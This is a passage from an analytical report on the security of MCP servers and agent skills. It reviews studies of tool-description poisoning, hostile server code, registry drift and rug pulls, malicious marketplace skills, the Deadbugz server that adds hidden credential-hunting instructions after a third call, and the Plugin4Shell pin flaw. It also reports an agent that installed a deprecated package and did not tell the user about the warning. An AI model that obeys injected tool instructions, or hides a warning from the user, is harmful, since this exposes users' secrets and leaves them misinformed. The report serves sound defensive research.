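"Safe" means that the attack failed, "partial" that it worked with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" that it worked undetected.

Huang and colleagues also looked for protections in each host. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions, and Cline and Gemini CLI checked them only partly. Only Cline prominently displayed all the values in a call and kept a full log that the user could read. It also recognised known attack patterns and warned about them. Claude Desktop gave warnings too, but its resistance to attacks came from the model. The researchers judged sandboxing from documentation without testing it.

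The table is a weak basis for ranking hosts. Cursor ran on several models under its default setting, so the models may account for some of its poor results. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because, the researchers found, they could not produce clickable links in a terminal, so those "safe" results have little to do with security. In the script test, Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly told to, which is a different failure from obeying a hidden instruction. The study also gives one verdict per test instead of a success rate, and the versions it tested are now almost a year old. Its firmest finding is the lack of checks on descriptions, because that doesn't depend on which model was running.

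### Attacks by the server's own code

A hostile server can do harm without manipulating the model. Zhao and colleagues built twelve servers, each with the attack in a different part, such as its launch settings, its startup code, or the code behind a tool. They ran most of them on five models, with 15 fresh attempts for every combination of host and model.

Six of the twelve attacks worked every time, in every combination tested. In one, the server supplied launch settings that gave it access to the user's entire disk, and no host flagged them. Four ran extra malicious code, at startup or when the user or the model used a feature of the server. The sixth returned malicious content as a tool result, which every model passed on to the user.

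The study tested old models, but their age hardly matters for the code attacks, because a local server's code runs whether or not the model calls a tool. Even a model that resists 99.6% of poisoned descriptions would not protect Ana from these attacks. She would need a limit on what the server's process can do, or a check on the code before it runs.

Checks on the code were not reliable either. Zhao and colleagues tested two scanners on 120 hostile servers they had generated. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which mainly inspects descriptions, detected four of the 120. It also had to start a server to scan it, so malicious startup code would already have run. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the code and settings, caught all ten servers with malicious startup code but only two of the ten that attacked through tool results. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about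 $0.50.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

"Attack success rate" can mean at least three things: how often the model follows the malicious instruction, how often the host then allows the action, or how often that action does harm. MCPTox measures only the first, while Huang and colleagues' verdicts combine the first two.

The July 2026 study gives some idea of the distance between the first and the last. Shaikh and Montaruli counted 2,113 successful attacks:

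- In 1,371 of them, the agent made the call the attacker wanted or read the planted file, but nothing reached the attacker's web server.
- In 487, a request reached that server without the secret.
- In 255, the secret arrived.

Verified theft occurred in about 2.8% of all valid runs, compared with the headline figure of 22.9%. The true rate of harm would probably lie between the two. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cases, the agent called a tool on the hostile server itself. The server in the experiment only recorded these calls, but a real attacker would have received whatever they contained.

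The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose users make 1,000 requests while a hostile server is connected. The model follows the malicious instruction in 20% of them, the host lets 50% of the resulting actions through, and 40% of those do harm:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 40 harmful requests in 1,000.

For the same attack, a study of the model alone would report that it follows the instruction 20% of the time, while a study of harm would report a rate of 4%. Switching to a model that follows the instruction only 2% of the time would cut the number of harmful requests from 40 to 4. Keeping the old model but having the host block 90% of the actions instead of half would cut it to 8.

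Each rate in the multiplication has to apply to the cases left over from the previous step. The first rate from MCPTox can't be multiplied by the second rate from the client comparison, because a host may be especially good or bad at stopping the actions that a weak model attempts. The formula also doesn't apply to a server whose own code does the damage, since that attack skips the first step and often the second.

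A low rate per request can still add up to a high risk over months of use. At 4% per request, 50 independent requests would give an 87% chance of at least one harmful request. Real requests are probably not independent, though. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the individual results were the same, so a model that resists a particular attack once will usually resist it again.

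### From the laboratory to a real installation

In all these experiments, the researchers had already connected the hostile server. They also chose the attack, which can push the rates up or down. Wang and colleagues designed their descriptions to be effective but did not adapt them to any particular defence, which a determined attacker would do.

The experiments often used permissive settings. Huang and colleagues gave the filesystem server access to the tester's whole home folder, whereas Ana's entry names a single practice folder. The July 2026 study ran thousands of automated trials without a person reading approval prompts. A careful user with narrow permissions should do better than these results suggest, but a user who approves everything may not.

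The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the experiments measured the base rate, the share of connected servers that are hostile. A census of real servers found no overt poisoning. Using the invented 4% from above, the chance that a request does harm is 4 in 10,000 if one connected server in a hundred is hostile, and 4 in a million if one in ten thousand is.

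## What censuses and scans show about real servers

How often users encounter a hostile or badly built server depends on what providers publish and run, which researchers have measured in two ways.

One way is to download the source code of thousands of servers and search it with a program that recognises signs of weakness. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, searched GitHub for keywords related to MCP. Many projects that mention MCP are not servers, so it scored each one on evidence such as its import statements and identified 17,845 likely servers. Reading code covers local servers as well as remote ones, but it doesn't show how anyone has set up a server or whether a remote provider runs the code it publishes.

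The other way is to probe the internet. The researcher sends an opening message in the MCP format to thousands of addresses, keeps those that answer correctly, and tests how they behave. The results describe servers that are running. But a probe can't reach a local server such as Ana's or one inside a company's network, and an ethical researcher stops where a server asks for a login.

### The August 2026 registry census

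Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected every entry in the official MCP registry in August 2026, a total of 21,643 servers with 72,606 published versions. Kraishan could fetch source code for 14,353 of the servers, about two thirds, and excluded the rest from the calculations instead of assuming they were clean. Another 2,548 servers pointed to code repositories that no longer existed.

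Most of the servers are obscure. The median server had one star on GitHub, where users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The census gives every server equal weight, so it describes what people publish, which may be quite different from what people install.

Kraishan's scanner searched the code for 31 text patterns that indicate eight classes of weakness. It read up to 40 files per repository, starting with the code most likely to handle tool calls. It flagged 15.2% of the servers for at least one weakness and 11.1% for a high-severity one. The high-severity classes are unauthenticated exposure, command injection, token passthrough and tool poisoning.

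| Weakness | What the scanner looked for | Servers flagged | Genuine, of 42 checked | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | A server open to the whole network, to any website, or without a login | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | Outside code loaded without a fixed version | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated fetch | A server that fetches any web address it receives | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
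| Command injection | Outside text that could run as a command | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Ambient authority | Permissions that are too broad | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
| Insecure secrets | Unsafe handling of passwords and keys | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | A caller's token forwarded to another service | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | Instructions to the model in tool metadata | 0% | None to check | None |

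### Correcting for false alarms

A text pattern can match harmless code, so Kraishan checked a sample by hand. The 414-row sample contained 42 findings from each of the seven classes that had any, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Kraishan multiplied the observed rate for each class by the scanner's precision for that class, which is the share of findings that were genuine.

For command injection, 7 of the 42 findings were genuine, a precision of about 0.17:

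1.06% × 7/42 = 0.18%

In other words, the scanner flagged 152 servers, but probably only about 25 of them had the weakness. For unauthenticated exposure the correction is much smaller:

9.57% × 30/42 = 6.83%

Few servers had more than one weakness, so adding the corrected rates for the high-severity classes gives a fair estimate of the total. The sum is 6.83 + 0.54 + 0.18 = 7.55%, which Kraishan rounds to 7.6%, down from 11.1% before the correction.

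The precision varies because some weaknesses, such as a missing version number, are visible in a single line. But whether outside text can run as a command depends on what the rest of the program does with it, which a text pattern can't detect.

The corrected rates are still rough. Kraishan alone labelled the sample, which had only 42 findings per class. For command injection, the 95% interval runs from 0.09% to 0.32%. The method also applies the precision of a single finding to a whole server. The scanner made 4,719 findings on 2,183 servers, and a server with several findings has more chances of having a real weakness, so the correction probably lowers the rates too far.

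Missed weaknesses could matter more. Kraishan found token passthrough in two of the 120 files that the scanner had passed. Kraishan treats this miss rate of 1.7% as small, but it is a rate per file, and the scanner read 248,817 files. If the 120 files were typical, the scanner missed this weakness in about 4,000 files, although it flagged only 98 servers for it. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they support Kraishan's advice to read the corrected rates as minimums.

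Studies that skip the correction can produce alarming figures. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) gathered 64,611 distinct servers and found that existing scanners flagged 96.89% of them as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were genuine, and the scanners often disagreed with each other. Using a language model as the scanner doesn't remove the problem. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities across 19,000 servers. The researchers passed a random 2,287 of them to an agent built on a different model, which kept only 438 for human review. The raw share of servers that a scanner flags is therefore not very informative until someone has checked a sample.

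### Silent drift

For each server version, the registry records a description of the server, the packages that contain its code, and any remote addresses. It does not record tool definitions, meaning the names, descriptions and schemas that the model reads. Kraishan found none in the 72,606 version records. A provider could poison a tool's description without changing anything in the registry.

Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

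Most of this silent drift was rewording. The description changed on 3,242 servers, while the remote address moved to a different hostname on 370. The registry limits a server's description to 100 characters (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*), so the typical silent change rewrites a one-line summary and may be no more than better marketing. The 40.6% figure doesn't measure how often providers change what their tools do, which can't be measured from the registry.

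The figure also excludes servers with a single version, which could not show any change. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers had some kind of change, and about 17% had a silent one.

Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 snapshots. Of the servers, 75.2% never changed any field of their entry. Over 30 days, 11.9% changed something and 3.3% changed their description. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes. New servers changed far more often than older ones.

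Kraishan reports that half of the servers that changed at all did so on the day they first appeared. A developer who corrects an entry hours after publishing it has probably done so before most users install the server, so Kraishan goes too far in concluding that what a user reviewed at installation had typically changed the same day.

Drift makes old reviews unreliable. Bharti, who runs a scanner of registry descriptions, found that 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts (4%) applied to text that the registry no longer showed. About half of those were already out of date when the scanner made them, because its copy of the registry had fallen behind. Rechecking only the servers with a history of changes would not have solved this, because in Bharti's test the 5% of servers that had changed their descriptions most included only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next.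 This method also could not catch new arrivals, which accounted for about half of the changes.

Silent drift may be a mild warning sign. In the census, servers with silent drift had almost three times the odds of a high-severity finding compared with other multi-version servers. Kraishan suggests that both come from careless development. Project size could also explain the link, since the comparison did not adjust for it. A large project probably publishes more versions, and it gives a scanner more code to flag.

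### Why a redirection is not proof of an attack

Of the registry's servers with several versions, 370 (4.2%) moved to a different hostname while keeping the same server name. These moves are the closest match in the registry to what a rug pull would look like. The protocol doesn't notify existing users of the change.

An honest provider might do this when switching cloud companies or buying its own domain, for example. Kraishan expects most of the 370 cases were routine migrations and does not claim any were malicious. The census compared registry records without contacting the servers, so it does not show what the servers at the new addresses did.

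The registry's name check, which Bharti says covers GitHub accounts as well as web domains, keeps strangers from making such a change. A thief with the provider's password could still make one, and the record would look the same as that of an honest migration. A dishonest provider can also change a server's behaviour without moving it, so checking for redirections would miss many rug pulls.

A redirection's effect on existing users depends on the host. If Ana's server configuration contains the old address, her host will keep using it until something updates the entry. New users and any host that looks up the name again get the new address immediately.

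Names that disappear and come back raise a similar worry, because an organisation may have already approved the name. Bharti counted 778 such returns. In 43, some part of the entry had changed, including the description in 12. The rest came back identical, which suggests that brief technical faults had caused the disappearances.

### Stars as a guide to safety

Users who can't read code often rely on popularity. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings (0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Of ten groups of servers sorted by stars, the second-lowest had the highest rate of high-severity findings, at 18.6%. The most popular group had the lowest, at 7.5%, but the rate didn't fall steadily in between.

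If two servers have code of the same size and age, one with 1,000 stars has about a fifth of the odds of a high-severity finding that one with no stars has. But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers have more findings, which cancels much of the advantage. The analysis didn't correct the scanner's findings for false alarms, which may also hide part of a real relationship between popularity and security.

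A server's connection method was more informative. Among servers that listed an outdated method called SSE, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those using the current method for remote servers. Kraishan thinks SSE is a sign of old and poorly maintained code.

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* reached a similar conclusion about stars. It compared 9,695 servers and found that the average number of security issues hardly changed with popularity. Development activity and the "verified" badges that some directories award were also poor guides to security. TrendAI sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in making free signals look inadequate, but the census supports its finding on popularity.

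Stars do show how many people a flaw might affect. TrendAI points out that even a moderate number of issues can reach a large audience when a server has tens of thousands of stars. An organisation could reasonably use stars to decide which servers to review first, as long as it doesn't use them as a substitute for review.

### The July 2026 internet scan

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked for running servers in four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026. The addresses came from eleven sources, including MCP directories, code repositories, public records of web certificates, and search engines for internet-connected machines. The last round started with 4,110 candidates. Over the four rounds, Padilla confirmed 640 different servers and fully tested 414 of them with the program Corvus. The security company Censys had counted more than 21,000 MCP endpoints in May, so the scan covered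 a small part of what is online.

Corvus sent unusual or malformed values to the tools and checked the replies for signs of a flaw. Padilla then reviewed the strongest results by hand and wrote advisories for 68 vulnerabilities. Nineteen were public, and the rest were still under embargo to give the maintainers time to fix them.

Padilla describes three of the public ones:

- A document search passed the user's query straight into a database command, so a caller could change what the command did.
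- A document-processing server fetched any web address it received. It took 11.9 seconds to respond when asked for an internal address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that led nowhere. Padilla concluded from the delay that the server could reach the internal address, and did not retrieve anything from it.
- Another server copied the caller's text into the instructions for its own language model, so a caller could rewrite those instructions.

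These are mistakes by honest developers. The attacker is a stranger who calls the server, and the immediate victim is the provider. A user like Ana is at risk if the server holds her data or her access keys, or if the attacker uses the flaw to control what the server sends her. Hostile servers, which were the subject of the experiments, are a different danger, and the 68 vulnerabilities are not evidence of how common such servers are.

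Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run commands on the server's machine without requiring a login. Padilla based the count on the tools' self-descriptions and ran only harmless test commands. Some of these tools may run in an isolated environment where they can do little damage.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Padilla thinks many were temporary deployments, such as previews and experiments on developers' laptops. A vulnerable server may disappear before anyone can report the problem, and the same code may then reappear at another address.

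### Why the scan and the census differ so much

Padilla's best-known figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) had no OAuth, the standard login method for remote MCP servers. The census flagged 9.57% of servers for unauthenticated exposure, which is a different measure taken on a different group of servers.

A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key or token, which is less flexible but keeps strangers out if the provider chooses it well. In the third round, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials. Padilla's discussion later gives 91.8% as the rate of "unauthenticated" servers, which contradicts the distinction between lacking OAuth and being open to everyone.

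The choice of servers also pushed the figure up. Padilla writes that the tests covered only servers that required no authentication, and servers that rejected the first messages dropped out. A group selected this way will contain few servers with a working OAuth login.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, give a better estimate for servers on the internet. They confirmed 7,973 live servers and recorded how each one controlled access:

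- 40.55% required no authentication.
- 29.00% used a fixed token or key.
- 30.45% used OAuth.

By this count, about 70% of remote servers lack OAuth but only 41% are open. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, which a company had meant for internal use, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

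The remaining gap between 41% and the census's 9.57% is mostly because the census includes many local servers in its total, and these don't need a login. The census was also based on code, so it could flag a server that nobody had put online and miss one whose owner had switched off the login during installation.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the rates can diverge. Suppose providers publish 1,000 servers, of which 150 run on the internet. Of those 150, 105 have no OAuth, and 60 of the 105 have no login of any kind. An internet scan could correctly report that 70% lack OAuth or that 40% have no login, while a census of all 1,000 could correctly report that 6% have no login.

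In TrendAI's audit, the share of servers with security issues depended on what counted as an issue. The audit found issues in 5,832 of 9,695 servers, or 60%. For 3,573 of them, the only issue was missing authentication. TrendAI did not consider this alarming by itself and excluded those servers from the count, which lowered the share to 23%.

An OAuth login doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that had one and found at least one flaw in every server. Of these, 96.6% had a problem with automatic client registration, the feature that makes the confused deputy attack on a proxy possible. The researchers could fully test only these 119 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, so the rates may not hold for the others.

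### Earlier measurements

The first large studies date from 2025, when there were fewer servers and the official registry did not yet exist or had only just opened. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers collected in March 2025 and reported general vulnerabilities in 7.2%. This is close to Kraishan's corrected 7.6%, but the similarity means little because the two studies searched for different weaknesses with different tools.

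In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the apparent growth was real. They collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces and found 8,060 valid servers. More than half of the listings were placeholders, copies, abandoned projects or other entries of little value, so a marketplace's server count may overstate how many useful servers it offers.

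Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found 833 vulnerable servers in four registries. On mcp.so, 4.4% of servers were vulnerable, compared with 1.2% on MCP Store. Li and Gao thought better vetting might explain MCP Store's lower rate. None of these three studies followed servers from one version to the next, so they don't measure drift.

### The absence of overt tool poisoning

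The census found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers. Kraishan calculates an upper bound of 0.027%, so this result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about four in 14,353.

This bound is too low. The scanner looked for poisoning only in tool definitions it could recover from the code, which it did for 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Applying the same formula to those 4,238 gives an upper bound of about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. Both bounds also assume that the scanner recognises every case of poisoning. Kraishan could not test this because the scanner reported no cases to check.

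The scanner's four patterns for poisoning covered text that told the model to ignore earlier instructions, hide its actions from the user or read files containing credentials, as well as the emphatic tags seen in published attacks. An attacker could avoid them by rewording the instruction. For example, a calm statement that all invoices must also go to a certain address looks suspicious only to a reader who knows the address is wrong. The scanner could also miss a description that the server downloads or assembles while running, and it had no access to a remote server's private code. Patterns for descriptions also miss attacks in a tool's own code, and even the specialised mcp-scan missed most of the hostile servers that Zhao and colleagues built.

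Several other studies did report cases, though most of their evidence is weak:

- Hasan and colleagues reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers. According to *AgentBound* (2025), a paper on restricting what servers can do, this rests on a scan of 73 servers, so the figure represents four of them.
- Li and Gao found suspicious tool metadata on 18 servers. In five cases the developer had apparently just mentioned one tool in another's description. One email tool, for instance, told the model which other tool would clear a message from the inbox.
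- TrendAI listed 185 "prompt injection" issues under malicious behaviour. Its examples include a trading server that could have altered an agent's behaviour, but it does not show that the developer intended this.
- Corvus flagged 47 of Padilla's 414 servers for tool poisoning. Padilla cautions that such counts are estimates, and one of the tests in this category flags any tool list that changes without notice, which an honest update can also cause.

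Li and Gao's email example shows why a stricter scanner would not solve the problem. Honest descriptions also give the model instructions, so a pattern broad enough to catch a politely worded attack would flag many honest ones too.

The registry removes known malware, so some hostile servers may have disappeared from it before August. Bharti counted only 133 servers that appeared during the 89 days and were missing at the end, and the entries don't show why they were gone.

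## What field tests and incidents show

The experiments began with a hostile server already connected, and the censuses counted what providers had published, so neither shows how a hostile extension gets from its maker to a user or how often that ends in theft. Security companies have tested how extensions reach users by putting harmless ones into real marketplaces. Attackers have also published harmful extensions, and records show how far some of these attacks got.

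### Test submissions to marketplaces

OX Security's April 2026 report, which started the dispute over local commands, also covered a test in which researchers submitted an MCP server containing a harmless demonstration to 11 marketplaces. Nine accepted it, including some with hundreds of thousands of visitors a month, according to the Russian security magazine Xakep. OX Security warned that thousands of developers could install a malicious server from one of these marketplaces before anyone detected it.

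The test shows that a stranger can easily get a server listed. It is weaker evidence that a harmful server would get through, because the test server contained little for a marketplace's malware scan to detect. OX Security projected the figure of thousands of installations. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected", but it was referring to how the official kits start local servers, so its reply doesn't address the finding about marketplaces.

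The security company AIR built a fake skill, got it into a popular marketplace and promoted it to users with an Instagram advertisement. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports AIR's claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The skill contained no malicious code, and every scanner AIR tried marked it as safe. It sent agents to a web address whose content AIR could rewrite at any time, and the payload only collected email addresses.

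The scanners checked only the skill's files, which were harmless. The instructions that mattered were on a page outside the skill. Pinning the skill's files would also have missed the change, because only the page changed.

AIR is the only source for the 26,000 figure, and The Hacker News (2026) advises scepticism because the company was launching its own skill marketplace. The Hacker News reported AIR's claim that it could have seized control of the agents, but AIR wrote in *Plugin4Shell*, a post of 17 September 2026, that it had "seized control of over 26,000 agents". The payload collected email addresses, which fits the milder claim better.

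### Taking over skills already in use

An attacker may not have to submit anything to a marketplace. Some marketplace entries point to a GitHub repository, and hosts fetch the skill from there. According to CraftedSignal (2026), a threat-intelligence service, if the owner of such a repository renames the GitHub account, the old account name becomes available, and whoever registers it can publish new content at the address the marketplace still lists.

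AIR counted 925 skills in this position, used by 134,000 agents. Its summary says the skills "were hijacked", but AIR presents this as its own research and names no attacker, so the figure is best read as the number of skills open to takeover.

An earlier study gives a much lower count. According to CraftedSignal, researchers collected 238,180 different skills and found that 121 of them, about 0.05%, led to seven vulnerable repositories. The most popular of the 121 had just over 2,000 downloads. The two counts may cover different marketplaces or use different definitions of a vulnerable skill. Both studies found a real weakness, but only AIR's figures suggest that it affects many users.

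The seven repositories each supplied about 17 skills on average, so taking over one could change many skills at once. A marketplace could fix all 121 vulnerable skills by correcting or removing the entries for those seven repositories. It would have to search for such repositories regularly, because owners keep renaming their accounts. Checking that a publisher controls the account name wouldn't help, since anyone who had taken over the name would pass.

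### Plugin4Shell

Pins are the usual defense against such changes. For a plugin, the pin is often the identifier of a commit, which is a saved state of the code. Software computes the identifier from the commit's contents, so different code should have a different identifier. A reviewer approves one commit, the marketplace records its identifier, and the host is supposed to install exactly that code.

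Four coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, requested the pinned commit from the plugin's repository but did not verify that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report a correct installation. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

AIR built working attacks in May 2026 and reported them in June, according to Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*. The four companies responded differently:

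- Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179.
- OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0.
- Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published the flaw in September.
- Google retired Gemini CLI without fixing it and directed users to its newer product, Antigravity.

The two fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real, because they don't depend on AIR's word. But AIR's headline that the flaw affected "millions of agents" refers to how many people use these products, and Trent mentions no attack that exploited the flaw.

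AIR calls the attack "zero-click", which is accurate for the victim because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. A harmless plugin could become malicious without any action by the user. But the attacker first needs control of the repository behind a plugin that a marketplace has already reviewed. A dishonest provider has that control from the start, while an outsider would need a stolen password or an abandoned account name like those behind the vulnerable skills.

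Marketplaces can do little about the flaw, because the host controls what it installs. AIR says a marketplace could block one form of the attack by restricting where plugins are stored, but that this would not protect Gemini CLI. In the same post, AIR also promotes its own marketplace and filter, saying their customers were unaffected.

An organisation that used these agents before the fixes can't tell from its list of pins which code its employees ran, because the list records only what reviewers approved. To find out what was installed, an investigator would have to examine the plugin files on each machine.

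### Malicious skills on public marketplaces

Attackers have published far more malicious skills than researchers have published test skills. The first large wave appeared on ClawHub, the community marketplace for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that became popular in early 2026. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills detected within a few days. They posed as useful automation and delivered backdoors, remote access tools and programs that steal passwords.

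The security company Koi initially found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown from 2,857 skills to over 10,700, and Koi's count had reached 824. Some of the newly counted malicious skills were disguised as security scanners. Koi calls the main campaign ClawHavoc. According to Trent, its skills contained instructions for agents to download and run a program that searched for saved browser passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

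Other studies found much lower rates. The security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub, and its reviewers confirmed malicious content in 76. Trent cites a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 to be malicious.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
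| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Analysis cited by Trent | Nearly 100,000 | 157 | About 0.2% |

The highest share is about 75 times the lowest. The studies looked at different collections at different times, and a marketplace under attack will have an unusually high share. They also counted differently. Snyk counted a malicious skill again each time someone republished it under a new name or author, which raises its total. In the analysis of nearly 100,000 skills, one attacker was responsible for more than half of the confirmed cases, so a single busy campaign can change the share greatly. None of these shares gives the chance that a particular user will install a malicious skill.

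Reports often quote a higher figure from the full version of the Snyk study, *Technical Report* (2026), which found at least one critical security issue in 534 skills (13.4%). That is seven times the number with confirmed malicious content, because critical issues can also include honest authors' mistakes. Scanner results vary as much for skills as they do for servers. CraftedSignal reports that in the study of 238,180 skills, the share that failed a scan ranged from 3.79% to 41.93%, depending on the scanner.

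Removal has been incomplete. At least eight of the 76 malicious skills were still on ClawHub when Snyk published its study. On skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel, attackers copied existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of these skills, citing the security company Zenity Labs. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but users still have to delete the copies they installed.

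The same attackers may target both skills and MCP servers. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by the security company Island, describes an operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. The fake skills and servers appeared over 600 times in public registries and catalogues. Island also reports more than 14 million downloads, but that total covers the whole operation, most of which was unrelated to agents.

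The August census found no poisoned tool descriptions, but it didn't cover skills. It also searched for instructions to the model, whereas many of the malicious skills delivered ordinary malware. A low rate of tool poisoning in one registry is therefore no reason to trust the skills on a different marketplace.

### Servers that turned hostile after a delay

The best-known malicious MCP server is postmark-mcp, a fake package from September 2025. It imitated a connection to Postmark, a service that sends email for other applications. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) recounts that the package first gained users, and then an update made it secretly copy outgoing email.

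This was a rug pull in the server's code. If Ana had asked her agent to send an invoice using the package, the approval prompt would have shown the right recipient and text, because the server did the copying after it received the call. If her configuration entry, like the one for her filesystem server, had no version number, a fresh installation would have fetched the harmful version.

Fogel focuses on a newer campaign, which the security company Pillar Security disclosed on 12 August 2026 under the name Deadbugz. Its server, called productivity-suite, offered two harmless-looking tools for formatting and summarising text. The server counted each client's tool calls. After the third call, it changed its tool descriptions and ready-made prompts to include instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and to hide this from the user.

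A reviewer who connected to the server and tried each tool once would have seen nothing wrong. Invariant Labs had demonstrated the same delay in April 2025 with its WhatsApp server, but the distribution method was new. The attacker sent 23 pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, to unrelated AI and developer projects on GitHub instead of waiting for users to find the server in a marketplace. Seventeen of them added the server's address to the project's MCP configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the developer's machine, and two tried to get the server listed in a directory.

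If a project had accepted the change, developers who downloaded its code could have received the server configuration too. None of the 23 requests had been merged through GitHub when Pillar Security checked. Project maintainers or others had closed 19, and four were still open. A closed request doesn't prove that anyone recognised the danger, because maintainers also close requests they simply don't want.

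The account behind Deadbugz made little effort to hide. It sent all 23 requests within 74 minutes, published the server's source code with the trigger in it, and linked to a public profile on X. Fogel treats the campaign as a real attack. The openness would also fit a prank or a careless experiment, but the server would have been no safer to connect to. Pillar Security sent harmless text to the running server and observed the change, so the delayed instructions are well established. It named no victims in its report.

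Fogel recommends that hosts ask for approval again when an approved server changes its tool descriptions. This would have exposed Deadbugz after the third call, but not postmark-mcp, where the harmful change was in the code.

### Deprecated servers that agents choose from memory

A user can also end up with a dangerous server without an attack. In November 2026 the security company Glow Labs published a study of coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, one its maintainers no longer support. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a typical case. A developer asked for a GitHub server. Although GitHub maintains one, the agent picked an old Anthropic reference server, whose repository carries a notice that it will get no more security updates.

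In 98% of the sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow Labs saw the pattern in several hosts, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow Labs looked only at sessions where an agent had chosen a deprecated server, and in 98% of them the model had supplied the server's name. This figure doesn't show how often agents choose deprecated servers. If agents set up servers in 10,000 sessions and picked a deprecated one in 100 of them, with the model supplying the name in 98, the figure would be 98%. It would also be 98% if agents picked a deprecated server in 5,000 of those sessions and the model supplied the name in 4,900.

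The proposed cause is plausible. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) explains a similar habit with older developer tools. A ten-year-old tool appears in thousands of articles and code examples, while its replacement may have six months of material. MCP is only two years old, so the imbalance must be smaller. But the reference servers were among the first that anyone wrote about, and a model trained on early guides would learn their names.

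Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the old reference servers. The worst was in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. Instructions hidden in text the agent read could make it start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The host treated that program as covered by the user's approval of web browsing.

When Glow Labs reported this, the maintainers closed the report as out of scope, saying they had archived the server in May 2025 and that no fix would come from that repository. They offered to look into marking the package as deprecated on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages from which npx fetches code. However, npx only shows a warning for deprecated packages and still installs them. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received the warning and installed it anyway, without telling the user about the warning.

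Removing the packages would be difficult. An owner can withdraw an npm package only if it has a single owner, had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and has no other public packages depending on it. The old GitHub server, which has six owners and had 185,239 downloads in a week, does not qualify. Together, the deprecated packages had over 17.3 million downloads after July 2025, though the number of affected users is unknown. Glow Labs had seen no attacks exploiting any of the four flaws.

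Help Net Security quotes a Glow Labs researcher on who could fix the problem. Hosts could refuse deprecated servers, but every host would have to do so. Updating the models would be expensive. Security companies could block the installation with a hook, which is the kind of product they sell. A simpler measure is to replace old servers with ones the services maintain themselves. Users can't tell from the name alone whether a package is deprecated, because the deprecated packages have the same `@modelcontextprotocol` prefix as Ana's filesystem server.

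The security company Aikido found that skills people had copied into 237 repositories referred to a package that did not exist. An Aikido researcher registered the name before an attacker could. After the first day's automated downloads, the package was still downloaded one to four times a day, which the researcher attributes to agents following the skills. The numbers are small, and the download record would look the same if a person had run the command by hand.

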